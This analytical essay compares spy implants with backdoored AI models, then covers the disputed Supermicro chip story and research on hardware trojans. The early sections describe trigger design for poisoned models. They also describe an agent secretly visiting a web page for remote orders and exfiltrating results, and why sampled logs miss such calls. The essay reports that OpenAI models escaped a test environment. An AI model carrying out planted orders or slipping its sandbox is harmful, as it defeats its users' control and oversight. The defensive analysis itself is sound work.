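De Muri and colleagues found a partial way round this. They made a trigger out of several common words, and the behaviour appeared in full only when all the words occurred together. Each word appeared often enough on its own in the training text to give the student a faint signal, and these signals were enough for it to learn the backdoor. If three words each appear in one prompt in 1,000, independently of one another, all three will appear together in one prompt in a billion, but about 3,000 prompts in a million will contain at least one. In practice, words on the same subject tend to appear together, so the backdoor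 would misfire more often than this calculation suggests.

Broad tendencies spread more easily than precise triggers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which limits its spread between developers. Tendencies can also pass through the content of the answers. CrowdStrike found its Tibet effect in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, although the two base models were different.

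### Newer releases and old copies

An implant in a router lasts at most as long as the router. A planted behaviour has no such limit, but users may abandon the model that contains it. Developers release stronger models every few months, and a company that uses a model through a standard interface can sometimes switch in an afternoon. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and had released V4 by the spring of 2026, and few office routers are replaced that quickly.

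Users who have built something on top of a model are slower to switch. If a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its own records and tested it for safety, it has to do both again to move to a newer release. Small models that do a routine job well, such as sorting emails, may stay in place for years because nobody thinks about them. Kaplan's 2026 demonstration used a model from the Qwen2.5 family, which dates from 2024.

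A behaviour can outlast the original model file by surviving in derivatives. Each adaptation inherits it only with some probability, although the House committees assume that adaptations inherit whatever the maker trained into the model. If a behaviour has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each adaptation, and three companies adapt the model in turn before it reaches a product, the behaviour has about a 51 per cent chance of being in that product. Of a thousand products descended from the model in this way, about 510 would contain it. That could be enough for a saboteur who wanted general disruption, but one targeting a single victim would have roughly even odds and no way to learn the result.

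The real chance at each step could be much higher or lower. Hirundo removed the gaps in Qwen's code by editing the weights, but it knew what it was trying to remove, whereas a company that fine-tunes a model to write better marketing copy isn't trying to remove such gaps.

A supplier that plants the behaviour in each new release does not need any single copy to last, but it risks discovery every time.

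### New orders for an implant

ANT implants could give the NSA remote control as well as lasting access. IRONCHEF, which the catalogue lists for HP servers, worked with an added hardware part that had its own radio link. If the NSA's spyware disappeared from a server, an operator could use IRONCHEF to enter the machine, find out why the spyware had gone, and reinstall it from a listening post. The operator could learn whether a technician had simply reinstalled Windows or had found the spyware, and could choose to stay away.

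Operators could also upgrade JETPLOW remotely and reprogram COTTONMOUTH while it was in use. The bug that alerted the Americans in 1983 was remote-controlled too. Such access lets a spy leave some decisions until after the implant is installed. In the Syrian operation, the NSA did not learn that the mobile phone network ran over the same lines until its beacon made contact.

Controlling an implant remotely takes attention and risks exposing it. TAO carried out 279 operations worldwide in 2010, according to Der Spiegel figures quoted by Schneier. Schneier agreed with the cryptographer Matt Blaze that the unit's work was "retail rather than wholesale", because the NSA had to place its tools on each target's equipment. Any communication with an implant can also reveal it, as happened with ZBT's routers.

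The weights of a published model are fixed, so the maker cannot correct a mistake in the trigger, add a new victim or call off the sabotage if the political situation changes. Information from one conversation is not available in the next unless some program saves it. The lack of any link back to the maker helps a saboteur in one way, because a defender who watches the network for a beacon will not see one.

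An implant in a firewall can also copy traffic without disturbing the owner's software. A poisoned model can carry out sabotage only through the text it passes to the surrounding program, even if the program never shows that text to a person.

### What an agent adds

Agents with tools narrow this gap considerably. In an agent, the program that runs the model adds the result of each command to the model's input before the model writes the next command. The weights don't change, but each result can contain new information, including new instructions.

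A saboteur could use this loop to imitate a beacon. The planted behaviour might be to visit a particular web page whenever the agent has internet access and carry out any instructions there. The owner of the page would learn from each visit that the model was running and roughly where. The owner could later change the orders by editing the page. The agent could send results back in an email or in the address of the next page it requested. If the page were empty, the model would carry on with its normal work.

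The weights would then need to contain only a general tendency to follow instructions from one source, and the saboteur could choose the victim and action later. This would remove much of the difficulty of designing a trigger in advance. It would also provide a crude way of stopping, since the page's owner could take it down. The 2026 paper *Sleeper Cell* extends research on hidden triggers to models that use tools. Kaplan's model, described earlier, was simpler because it used a fixed address learned in training and could not receive new orders.

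A model that imitated these implants would still depend on the victim, because it has only the tools that its user connects. An implant such as COTTONMOUTH brings its own radio, and HALLUXWATER ran on the device that filtered the traffic. A model also works above the operating system, unlike a firmware implant, so the user's own software can inspect and refuse each request.

### Isolation, permissions and logs

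Isolating the model from the outside world cuts off both the beacon and new commands. It can still do damage through its answers, for example by leaving one intruder out of a summary of an attack log, but it can't send out the data it has processed.

The isolation has to hold against the agent as well as against outsiders. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped their test environment even though nobody had planted a behaviour in them. A capable agent with a command line and a badly configured network may find a connection that its owner did not know about.

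Restricting a model's permissions limits the damage where isolation is impractical. An assistant that only summarises research papers does not need to send email. If an assistant does need to, the surrounding program can allow messages only to addresses inside the company, which would have stopped the email in Kaplan's simulation. The program must enforce this rule, because a rule written into the model's instructions works only if the suspect model follows it.

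Some uses leave little room for such limits. A coding agent may need to install packages, run programs and read most of a company's source code, and many people grant these permissions without much thought. If a poisoned agent can also write to the machine's firmware, it could install a conventional implant with its own connection to an operator. The weights would then have provided the initial access, and the rest of the attack would resemble one using an implant from the ANT catalog. Signed firmware blocks some ways of installing such an implant.

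Logs are a weaker alarm than people may expect. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and staff read a random one per cent of them, they have a one per cent chance of reading any particular malicious call. If the agent makes 30 malicious calls, the chance that staff read at least one is about 26 per cent, and they would still have to recognise it as malicious. An automatic check for unfamiliar destinations would do better, although a careful saboteur could hide data in a message to a familiar one.

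Logs become much more useful once someone has found the planted behaviour. Every exact copy of a model behaves the same way, so when one company discovers a telltale address or phrase, all the others can search their own logs for it. Cisco's customers had nothing comparable to search for in 2014. The search works only for companies that kept their logs and know which model they were running at the time, and under which name.

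## The disputed Bloomberg report on Supermicro server boards

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published "The Big Hack", in which Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, a Californian company. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and Bloomberg stood by its reporters. It is the best-known allegation about a Chinese implant, but it isn't supported by either of the best kinds of evidence about hardware implants, which are the spies' own documents, such as the ANT catalog, and equipment that somebody took apart, such as the embassy typewriters.

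### What Bloomberg reported

Supermicro sells motherboards for servers and specialised machines worldwide, and contractors in China made nearly all of them. AIwire's *Bloomberg* summarises the central episode of the Bloomberg report, which began in 2015, when Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, a start-up whose software compressed video, including drone footage for the CIA. Amazon hired a company from Ontario to check Elemental's security. According to the report, the testers found a chip little bigger than a grain of rice on Elemental's servers, which Supermicro had assembled, and the chip was not part of the board's design. Amazon reported it to the American authorities. Elemental's servers were also in Defense Department data centres and on Navy warships.

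Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley, discussed the technical side of Bloomberg's article on the day it appeared, in *The China SuperMicro Hack* (2018). He describes Bloomberg's claim that Chinese operatives bribed, threatened or cajoled at least four subcontracted factories into altering the boards. Bloomberg said almost 30 companies received the boards but named only Apple and Amazon.

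If this is true, the operation was less selective than interdiction, because the tampering happened before anyone knew where most of the boards would go. The operators would have sorted the victims afterwards. Weaver notes that they could have ignored most of the servers that connected to them and waited for a valuable one.

Bloomberg relied on 17 sources and named none of them. Six were current or former senior national security officials, who described the discovery of the chips and a government investigation. One of these officials and two people at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave the details of the Elemental case. Three people at Apple and four of the six officials said Apple was a victim. Seventeen sources is a large number for an espionage story, but individual claims had far fewer.

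### How a small chip could take over a server

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* points out that Bloomberg gave few technical details. Outside researchers therefore had to work out the likely mechanism, and they concentrated on the BMC, the board's built-in management computer.

When the board receives power, the BMC loads its firmware from a small memory chip over a few wires. An extra part connected to those wires could let most of the data through and replace the rest with its own bytes, so that the BMC runs the attacker's code. Weaver also described a cruder method, in which the factory adds a second memory chip that holds corrupted contents, disguises it as another component, and rewires the board to ignore the original chip. Such memory chips can measure less than a millimetre on each side and need only two connections.

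The altered BMC would contact a server under Chinese control and wait for instructions. Because a BMC can restart the machine and reinstall its operating system, whoever ran that server could do almost anything a technician standing next to the machine could do.

The security company NCC Group noted that an attacker could more easily rewrite the firmware without adding hardware, because many BMCs did not check it for a valid signature. An audit of the memory chip would reveal the change, but it would miss an added chip that altered the data on its way to the BMC, because the stored firmware would be intact. An attacker might therefore have had a reason to add a chip, although someone could then find it on the board.

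### Denials from the companies and the agencies

Apple, Amazon, Supermicro and the Chinese government all rejected the story. Amazon gave the most specific reply, saying "It's untrue that AWS knew about a supply chain compromise" and denying that it had worked with the FBI on malicious hardware. Supermicro said that no government agency had ever contacted it about the alleged chips. Krebs observed that such categorical statements left the companies little room to backtrack later. He had heard similar allegations about Supermicro earlier in 2018 and tried hard to verify them, but could not. He did not count this against Bloomberg, whose reporters had worked on the story for more than a year.

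Within days, the US Department of Homeland Security and British cybersecurity officials said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials (Engadget, 2018). That is weaker than a finding that the chips did not exist, since an agency can say it without having examined any servers.

George Stathakopoulos, Apple's vice president for information security, then wrote to the commerce committees of both houses of Congress that Apple's tools constantly scan for outgoing traffic of the kind Bloomberg had described. "Nothing was ever found," he wrote, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tells Congress 'Nothing Was Ever Found'* (2018). This was a relevant check, although it would catch only traffic that the tools could see and recognise. Fox Business' *Apple tells Congress that China has not hacked its servers* quotes his complaint that some of the claims about Apple came from a single anonymous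 source. In a passage that SecurityWeek reproduces, he wrote that Apple had repeatedly asked Bloomberg for details of the chips and received only "vague secondhand accounts".

According to the technology blog Pixel Envy (2021), either the reporters were completely wrong or the companies had told lies that would carry severe penalties if evidence emerged. A third possibility is that a few employees were helping a secret investigation and the people who wrote the denials did not know. This explanation fits Amazon poorly because the company denied specific events and had strong reason to ask the staff involved first.

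Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security specialist whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, also expressed doubts. He had explained to the reporters how implants could work in theory, and it worried him that the attack in the article matched his explanations so closely. *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021), published in Fortune, lists the loss of his support among the story's early setbacks.

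Fitzpatrick's worry makes the article's pictures weaker evidence that the attack happened. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher who had been studying hardware implants, wrote in *Modchips of the State* that the main illustration put the chip exactly where he would have put it, on an unused space between the BMC and its memory. He took this as a sign that Bloomberg had consulted people who understood the subject, but he also noted that the picture was an artist's conception. Reporters who had asked several experts how such an attack would work could have produced an equally convincing picture even if the attack had never happened.

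American officials became blunter as the weeks passed. Business Insider (2018) reported that Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had seen no evidence for the story. Supermicro later collected other officials' remarks, choosing ones that supported its case. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said "we've seen no evidence" of manipulated Supermicro products, and the NSA called itself "befuddled". Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the claim about his company was "100 percent a lie" and asked Bloomberg to retract it. Andy Jassy, who ran AWS, did the same.

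Bruce Schneier, who has written for years about how easily spies can tamper with equipment, did not believe the story either. In Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), he granted the attack was plausible but argued that if anyone had put chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph would have appeared by then. He also thought an attacker had easier and less obvious ways into a network.

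### The outside investigation

Supermicro hired an investigations firm in October 2018 and announced the result on 11 December. In a letter to customers, Supermicro (2018) said the firm had tested a representative sample of its boards and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". The sample included the type of board that Bloomberg had pictured, boards bought by companies mentioned in the article, and newer boards. The letter did not name the firm, but a person familiar with the work told Reuters that it was Nardello & Co (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*).

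Supermicro also said that its own employees inspect boards at the contractors' factories by eye, by camera and by electrical test, and that no single employee or contractor has unrestricted access to a complete board design. These measures would make a careless addition hard to hide. They would be less useful against the attack Bloomberg described, in which the factories changed the design itself, unless the inspectors compared the boards with an untouched copy of the design.

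Supermicro chose and paid the investigators, and its letter did not give the number of boards they tested. That number affects how likely they were to find an altered board. A firm that tests 100 boards picked at random is almost certain to find an extra chip if one board in ten has one, but has only about a 10 per cent chance if one in a thousand does. The result is therefore strong evidence against widespread tampering with the boards in the sample, but much weaker evidence against a small number of altered boards sent to a few customers. Bloomberg's account fell between these two cases, since it involved almost 30 companies but did not say that every board they bought had a chip.

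### "The Long Hack"

In February 2021 the same two reporters published a follow-up, "The Long Hack". They did not retract the original article, but wrote that it had "only captured part of a larger chain of events". According to Data Center Dynamics, the follow-up added that the Defense Department had found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending network data to China, that the FBI had begun an investigation around 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro employees, and that Intel had suffered an intrusion in 2014. It also reported that American officials had kept Supermicro machines away from classified networks but left many others in place, so they could learn what the attackers were after before revealing that they knew.

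Bloomberg also had more people speaking on the record. Several technology company employees said the FBI had briefed them, and an executive who had worked at Cisco and Microsoft described an Air Force briefing. He said the chip was "architected onto the final device", not soldered on by someone in a hotel room. Schneier now took a different view. *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2021) presents the allegations as fact and quotes Bloomberg's statement that 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials knew of the federal scrutiny.

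Bloomberg's follow-up alleged a different kind of tampering, on a different scale. It attributed the 2010 incident to malicious code in the chips that start up a server, a firmware change that requires no extra part. The Intel case involved Supermicro's website for software updates. Supermicro confirmed that an Intel employee had once raised a concern, which it said it could not verify, and that it had since replaced the site with a more secure one. Tampered firmware and malicious updates are well-documented methods, so these episodes are easier to believe than the rice-sized chip, but they are weak evidence that the chip existed.

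In its new article, Bloomberg did not develop its claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned them only to note that they had asked for retractions. Joseph Menn of Reuters joked that the article was "the weirdest retraction I have ever read". Matt Tait, a security specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, objected to its "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". He said Bloomberg should publish documents if it had them, and otherwise should not have run the story.

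Tait's objection applies particularly to the briefings. Ten people who attend the same FBI briefing can all truthfully report what the FBI told them, but they are still only one source for what was on the boards. The briefings may have been accurate, or they may have described a suspicion that the FBI later abandoned. Bloomberg did not know whether the investigation was still open or how it had ended.

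Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and said that none of the agencies had ever contacted it about an investigation. That is weaker evidence against the report than it sounds, because a secret counterintelligence investigation would not normally involve warning the company. Supermicro also quoted the NSA, which told Bloomberg that it could not confirm that the incident had occurred. Bloomberg still had no chip to show, and Hackett asked why none had turned up in public in the two years since the first article.

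### Demonstrations with real hardware

Researchers have shown that the basic idea works. At the end of 2018, Hudson demonstrated that a small device on the wires between a server's BMC and its memory could interfere with the firmware as it loaded and subvert the server. In 2019, Monta Elkins used the tiny microcontroller described earlier in a similar attack on a firewall.

Both men built their own implants, showing that an attacker does not need a state's resources to make one and that, contrary to what critics said, a part so small can affect a whole server. Their work does not help establish whether Chinese operatives put one on Elemental's servers. A demonstration on one board in a laboratory also does not show that a factory could add the part to thousands of boards, keep them all working, and get them past the customer's inspectors. Dark Reading's *Supermicro* quotes the analyst Patrick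 Moorhead, who found the attack "plausible in theory" but saw no merit in the story without the chips themselves.

### Easier routes into the same controller

Schneier's point about easier methods has become stronger with time. In August 2026 HD Moore, the founder of runZero, which sells software for finding vulnerable devices on a network, presented a large study of BMCs at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports 123 confirmed flaws, which his team had written up in 35 draft advisories covering eight manufacturers. The products runZero lists as affected include some from Supermicro, HPE and Dell.

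Moore found 83,659 BMCs exposed to the public internet. According to TechSpot, 54 per cent of exposed controllers have at least one critical flaw. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that an attacker already inside a company network could get into about a third of the controllers there without cracking a password, up from about 12 per cent before the new research.

Supermicro had tried to fix an earlier password leak by adding a hard-coded password to its firmware, which gave intruders another way in. Moore also found that weak firmware checks on some Supermicro, Dell and H3C systems could let an intruder with administrator access install a lasting implant. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a related flaw, reported by an NVIDIA researcher, that let altered BMC firmware pass the signature check.

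The controllers' passwords are another weakness. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the internet, most of them Supermicro's. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), about two-thirds would give a stranger data for guessing a password offline, a flaw that has been public since 2013. Supermicro now ships each board with a unique password of ten capital letters, but eight graphics processors could try all 141 trillion or so combinations in roughly an hour.

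Attackers have used such openings. In 2021 an Iranian security company, Amnpardaz, described iLOBleed, an implant in the firmware of HPE's BMCs that could erase a server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the implant faked a successful upgrade and remained installed. In June 2025 CISA added a flaw in another widely used BMC to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, according to runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*. These cases show that an intruder can gain the kind of control Bloomberg described without touching a circuit board.

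A chip fitted at the factory would still have advantages over Moore's methods, which require the attacker to reach the BMC. A well-run data centre blocks incoming connections to it, but the chip could make an outgoing connection, which many networks restrict less strictly. The chip would also survive the software updates that close the flaws Moore used. But an intelligence service would have had to recruit people at several factories and leave physical evidence with every customer. Using an existing flaw would have taken much less effort and been easy to mistake for ordinary crime.

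### Evidence that only a few people hold

Weaver expected other companies to confirm the story within weeks. He argued that every Supermicro customer now had a reason to check its servers, and that any company that found an altered one could give it to a security firm eager for publicity. His reasoning was sound, so the failure of his prediction is evidence against the story.

A rough calculation suggests how much the companies' silence counts against the report. If 30 companies had altered boards, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of finding a chip and making it public within two years, the chance that none would do so is only about 4 per cent. If each had a 2 per cent chance, it is about 55 per cent, and their silence would be very weak evidence. The true chance depends on how many companies examined their boards properly and how many would have accepted the embarrassment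 of speaking out. A request for secrecy from the American government would have lowered the chance for all of them at once. Krebs thought that the military usually classifies discoveries of this kind quickly, which would explain why the public seldom hears of them.

The same secrecy makes the claim hard to refute. If the boards exist, they belong to a few companies and government agencies, and nobody else can inspect them. Apple stopped using Supermicro's servers in 2016 and disputes Bloomberg's explanation of why. It cannot now prove that every board it once owned was free of implants, and examining thousands of other Supermicro boards would not prove it either.

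Other researchers could check VulnCheck's findings about the ZBT routers against the manufacturer's published firmware. Bloomberg, by contrast, gave outsiders no serial number, no chip and no address that the chips were supposed to contact. With the address alone, thousands of companies could have searched their own network records for it.

Supermicro's share price fell sharply after the disputed allegation and then recovered, and the company moved manufacturing out of China because its customers were worried. Fear of an implant can therefore affect where companies buy and build equipment even if the implant never existed.

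Something may well have happened at Supermicro. Bloomberg's sources could have been describing altered firmware, a malicious update, an investigation that came to nothing, or a real chip that the government has kept secret. But the case can't be counted as a successful state implant alongside the NSA's Syrian operation or the Soviet typewriters unless someone produces an altered board with a documented history and lets laboratories that neither Bloomberg nor Supermicro chose take it apart.

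## Trojans built into chips, and how well they can be found

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. An inspector who finds an extra part on a server board can photograph it, but a trojan adds nothing to the board. The chip has the right markings and works normally, and the change may be smaller than the wavelength of visible light. Most of the public evidence comes from the laboratories of researchers who have openly built such trojans since about 2008 to learn what an attacker could do and what an inspector would see.

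### Trigger and payload

A trojan usually has two parts. The trigger is circuitry that responds to a rare condition inside the chip, and the payload is the harmful change that follows, such as letting an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) notes that a more elaborate trigger is less likely to go off during a test but takes more circuitry, which an inspector is more likely to notice in an image of the chip or in its power use.

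Functional testing means feeding inputs to a finished chip and checking the outputs. Manufacturers use it to find defects, so they choose inputs that exercise as many as possible of the design's gates, the small circuits that each carry out one logical operation. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues note in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that this method is poorly suited to finding trojans, because the tester does not know what the trojan's gates look like and so cannot choose inputs to exercise them.

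A random test has about a 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 chance of activating a trigger that needs one exact 64-bit value, as in the earlier example. A million testing machines, each trying a billion values a second, could get through every value in about five hours, but no manufacturer tests chips on that scale. With only a little more circuitry, an attacker can make the trigger require two such values in a row, and the same machines would then need around 10 million billion years.

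Unlike a neural network, a circuit can match its trigger exactly, so a chip trojan could be in millions of machines without the accidental activations that might expose a poisoned model.

### A processor with a hidden password

In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues showed in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* how much an attacker could do with a small change to a processor. They altered Leon3, an open-source processor design with about 1.79 million gates, in two ways. They then ran a full Linux system on the altered processor, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

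The first alteration added 959 gates, an increase of 0.05 per cent. The processor stopped enforcing the rules that keep programs out of each other's memory when a particular series of bytes passed through it. An ordinary program could then give itself administrator privileges.

The second added 1,341 gates, or 0.08 per cent, and gave the processor a hidden mode for running instructions that no software on the machine could see. To use it, the attacker sent the machine an unrequested network packet. The operating system had to read the packet before discarding it, which loaded the attacker's hidden code. The attacker could then log in to any account with the password "letmein", after which the code removed itself.

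This trojan gives its operator the kind of control the NSA had over its firmware implants, because a later packet can carry different code.

The attack would have been hard to detect from the machine's speed. Logging in through the back door and stealing a password file slowed other programs by 1.34 per cent on average, while doing the same with the real password slowed them by 1.32 per cent. The slowdown reached 13 per cent, which a careful administrator might notice, only when the hidden mode ran all the time.

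Exhaustive testing would not have helped either, because even a modest processor has at least 2^655,872 possible internal states, according to calculations by King and colleagues.

Their attacker needs access to the design while engineers are still writing it. Becker and colleagues doubt that a foundry, the factory that makes the chip, could do the same. A foundry normally receives only the finished layout, so it would have to find room there for the extra gates and connect them. Anyone who compared images of the chip with the layout could see the added gates.

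### Changes without new gates, and a trigger made of one

In 2013, Becker and colleagues described a Trojan that adds no gates or wires. A transistor depends on dopants, impurities that the factory adds to regions of the silicon to control how they conduct. By swapping the type of dopant in a few places, the researchers could make a gate give the same output whatever its input. The wiring stays as designed, so a photograph of it would match the layout.

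The researchers applied the idea to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce 128 unpredictable bits at a time for uses such as encryption keys. They fixed most of its internal values at constants known to the attacker and left only *n* bits free to vary, where the attacker chooses *n*.

If *n* is 32, each number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second could try them all in about four seconds. With the full 128 bits, it would need about 10^22 years. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests for randomness, because its last step is encryption, which makes even very predictable inputs look random. As with the suspected back door in Dual_EC, only someone who knows the secret values can predict the output.

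A random number generator is an unusually good target for a dopant trojan because its users never know what the correct output should have been. Yang and colleagues note that dopant changes can only modify existing circuits, which makes a sophisticated trigger difficult to build. A dopant trojan in an ordinary arithmetic circuit would therefore be more likely to produce wrong answers during testing.

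Yang and colleagues designed an attack that lets a foundry add a proper trigger as well. Their attacker has only the finished layout and cannot enlarge the chip or move anything on it, but most layouts contain small empty spaces. They put a capacitor, a component that stores charge, in one of these spaces, where it collects a little charge each time a chosen wire switches on or off. The charge leaks away if the wire switches rarely, but if it switches very often in a short time, the capacitor fills and the payload changes the bit that records whether the running program has the operating system's privileges.

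This attack can need as little as one gate, while an ordinary digital counter for the same job would take hundreds. The researchers had a chip made with the trojan inside OR1200, another open-source processor. A specially written program with no privileges could trigger the trojan, but a varied set of standard test programs did not.

The analogue trigger is less precise than a digital one. Temperature, voltage and small differences between chips affect how fast the capacitor charges, so the same trojan might be impossible to set off in some chips and too easy in others. An attacker who wants it to work in every chip has to accept a greater risk that it goes off by accident. The attacker must also get a program running on the victim's machine, though the program needs no special permissions.

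### Comparison with a trusted chip

The NSA found Soviet bugs in US embassy typewriters by comparing X-rays of the machines with X-rays of a clean one. Chip inspectors can similarly compare a suspect chip with a golden chip, which is known to contain no malicious changes. They run the same inputs through both and compare power consumption, timing, heat or radio emissions. The Trojan doesn't have to be triggered, because even idle circuitry draws a little current.

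According to Becker and colleagues, the method can usually detect a trojan only if it is at least roughly a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the chip's size. The 1,341 gates that King and colleagues added to their small processor made up about one part in 1,300, which is probably detectable. In a chip with a billion gates, the same addition would be about one part in 750,000 and would probably be lost among the ordinary differences between chips. An attacker can also make the trojan harder to detect by designing it to draw constant power.

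Inspectors also have to establish that their golden chip is clean. They usually do this by taking chips apart and photographing them layer by layer, which destroys them. King and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a whole chip's circuit can take up to a week and cost up to $250,000, though that price comes from a 2000 magazine article. If a foundry has altered the master pattern from which it prints every chip, thoroughly examining one chip is enough to find the change. If only one chip in a hundred is altered, inspectors need to examine 299 chips chosen at random for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one, which would cost about $75 million at that price.

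X-ray imaging could in theory check every chip without damaging it, but the sharpest versions currently need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Comparing a chip with a trusted "golden" chip also can't reveal a trojan that was already in the design, because the golden chip would contain it too.

### Forty planted differences

In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Bochum, Germany, published *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a test that compared chips with their design files and needed no golden chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the method. One of the team, Thorben Moos, had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them made at four successive process sizes, from 90 nanometres down to 28. He could not alter the finished chips, so he changed the design files, which created small differences between each chip and its file. His colleagues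 then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

The team stripped the chips with chemicals and machinery and took several thousand images of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. These layers contain the standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. A program aligned the images with the design and compared them cell by cell.

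The researchers found 37 of the 40 modifications, including every one on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips. The three they missed were on the 28-nanometre chip. The program also wrongly flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000. If an analyst needed a minute to dismiss each false alarm, checking them all would take about one working day. At the same false-alarm rate, a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 33,000 false alarms, which would take nearly 70 working days to check.

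This is the best public evidence that inspectors can find small changes in real silicon, but it has two limits as a measure of detection. The researchers swapped cells only to create differences, whereas a spy would choose replacements that are hard to see. The images also had to be very clean, because a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Ruhr University Bochum reports that the team hoped better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning would help catch the three changes it had missed.

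### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reexamined the published images to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves had caused the missed detections. They focused on vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright spots in the images. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell to remove most of the dirt and noise, which gave them a clean map of its vias. They then scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions from 0 to 1, based on the share of vias that matched.

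The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older technologies and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre chip. Five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip scored a perfect 1, compared with one pair each on the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. The closest pair on the 65-nanometre chip scored 0.97. Most of the look-alike pairs do opposite things, such as one cell that passes a signal on unchanged and another that reverses it.

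Sharper images would therefore not solve the whole problem. Still, the researchers' improved method did better on the 2023 cell replacements. The table covers 24 of the 40 original changes, six for each technology.

| Technology | Missed in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
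| 40 nm | 0 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0 | 343 | 91 |

Dorschel and colleagues say that their method reduced false alarms in three of the four cases, but these figures show a reduction in only two. The problem at 65 nanometres came from bright flaws in the images, which the program mistook for vias. The researchers suggest running the old and new methods together because they tend to fail for different reasons.

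The new method found all 24 because none of those swaps used a perfect look-alike. To show what a better-informed attacker could do, the researchers altered the design of Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping three cells in a 65-nanometre version, or two in a 28-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. An inspector with images like those from Bochum would not detect these swaps.

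Dorschel and colleagues did not have these altered chips made. Their trojan has no trigger, so a tester would find it at once by running a program that tries something forbidden and checking that the processor refuses. They acknowledge that a version with a trigger would need many more swapped cells.

They also found that if designers leave both members of each look-alike pair out of a chip, any cell an attacker swaps in will have a visibly different pattern from the one it replaces. On the 28-nanometre design, this meant avoiding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. The defence doesn't protect chips already in use, which can't be patched to remove a trojan.

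All these results assume an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another. A foundry that changed the dopants would leave the vias where they were. Some electron microscope techniques can reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that using them on a whole chip would be costly and difficult. They also expect look-alike cells to become more common as chips shrink, though they base this on only one 28-nanometre library. Factories began mass-producing 28-nanometre chips around 2011, and the processors in AI data centres are now made with processes several generations smaller.

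### Machine learning and checks on the design

Machine learning has so far been more useful for extracting features from chip images than for deciding whether a chip has been altered. Dorschel and colleagues review programs that learn to outline cells and locate vias in microscope images. One group built specially protected cells into the chip so that its program could learn from the chip it was inspecting, without a golden chip. Such programs can save analysts a great deal of time, but they cannot detect a change that the images don't show. Dorschel and colleagues compared the positions of vias to find the three changes missed in 2023, without training a neural network.

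Comparing a chip with its design file also cannot reveal a trojan that a corrupt employee or an outside supplier put into the design, because the chip will match the file. Reviewers have a better chance of finding such a trojan in the design code than in the silicon. King and colleagues' hidden mode took 117 extra lines, about 1 per cent of the processor's code, but the resulting gates made up less than 0.1 per cent of the circuit.

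Engineers can also use formal verification, which mathematically proves that a circuit has a stated property, for example that no unprivileged program can reach protected memory. The proof covers every input, so it will detect a trojan that violates the property even if the trigger is rare. But engineers have to think of the right property and need access to the design. Buyers of ready-made circuit blocks often lack that access, and a supplier who planted a trojan will not do the verification honestly.

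King and colleagues considered buying processors from several sources and letting them outvote a bad one. According to established theory, this takes four chips in total to tolerate one malicious chip and seven to tolerate two. Few products can bear the cost, and the chips need to come from different factories.

### The disputed back door in a military chip

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of the security company Quo Vadis Labs announced that they had found a back door in a commercial chip, the ProASIC3. This FPGA came from the American company Actel, which another American company, Microsemi, had bought in 2010. Microsemi sold the chip as highly secure, and its uses included military equipment.

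The two researchers took very sensitive measurements while the chip processed commands sent to its test port, and used them to extract a secret key that appeared nowhere in the public documents. They said that anyone with the key could read or rewrite the customer's design, and that no update could close the opening because it was in the silicon. A draft of their paper spread online in May, and some commentators assumed China was responsible, though the researchers had no evidence of who had put the feature there.

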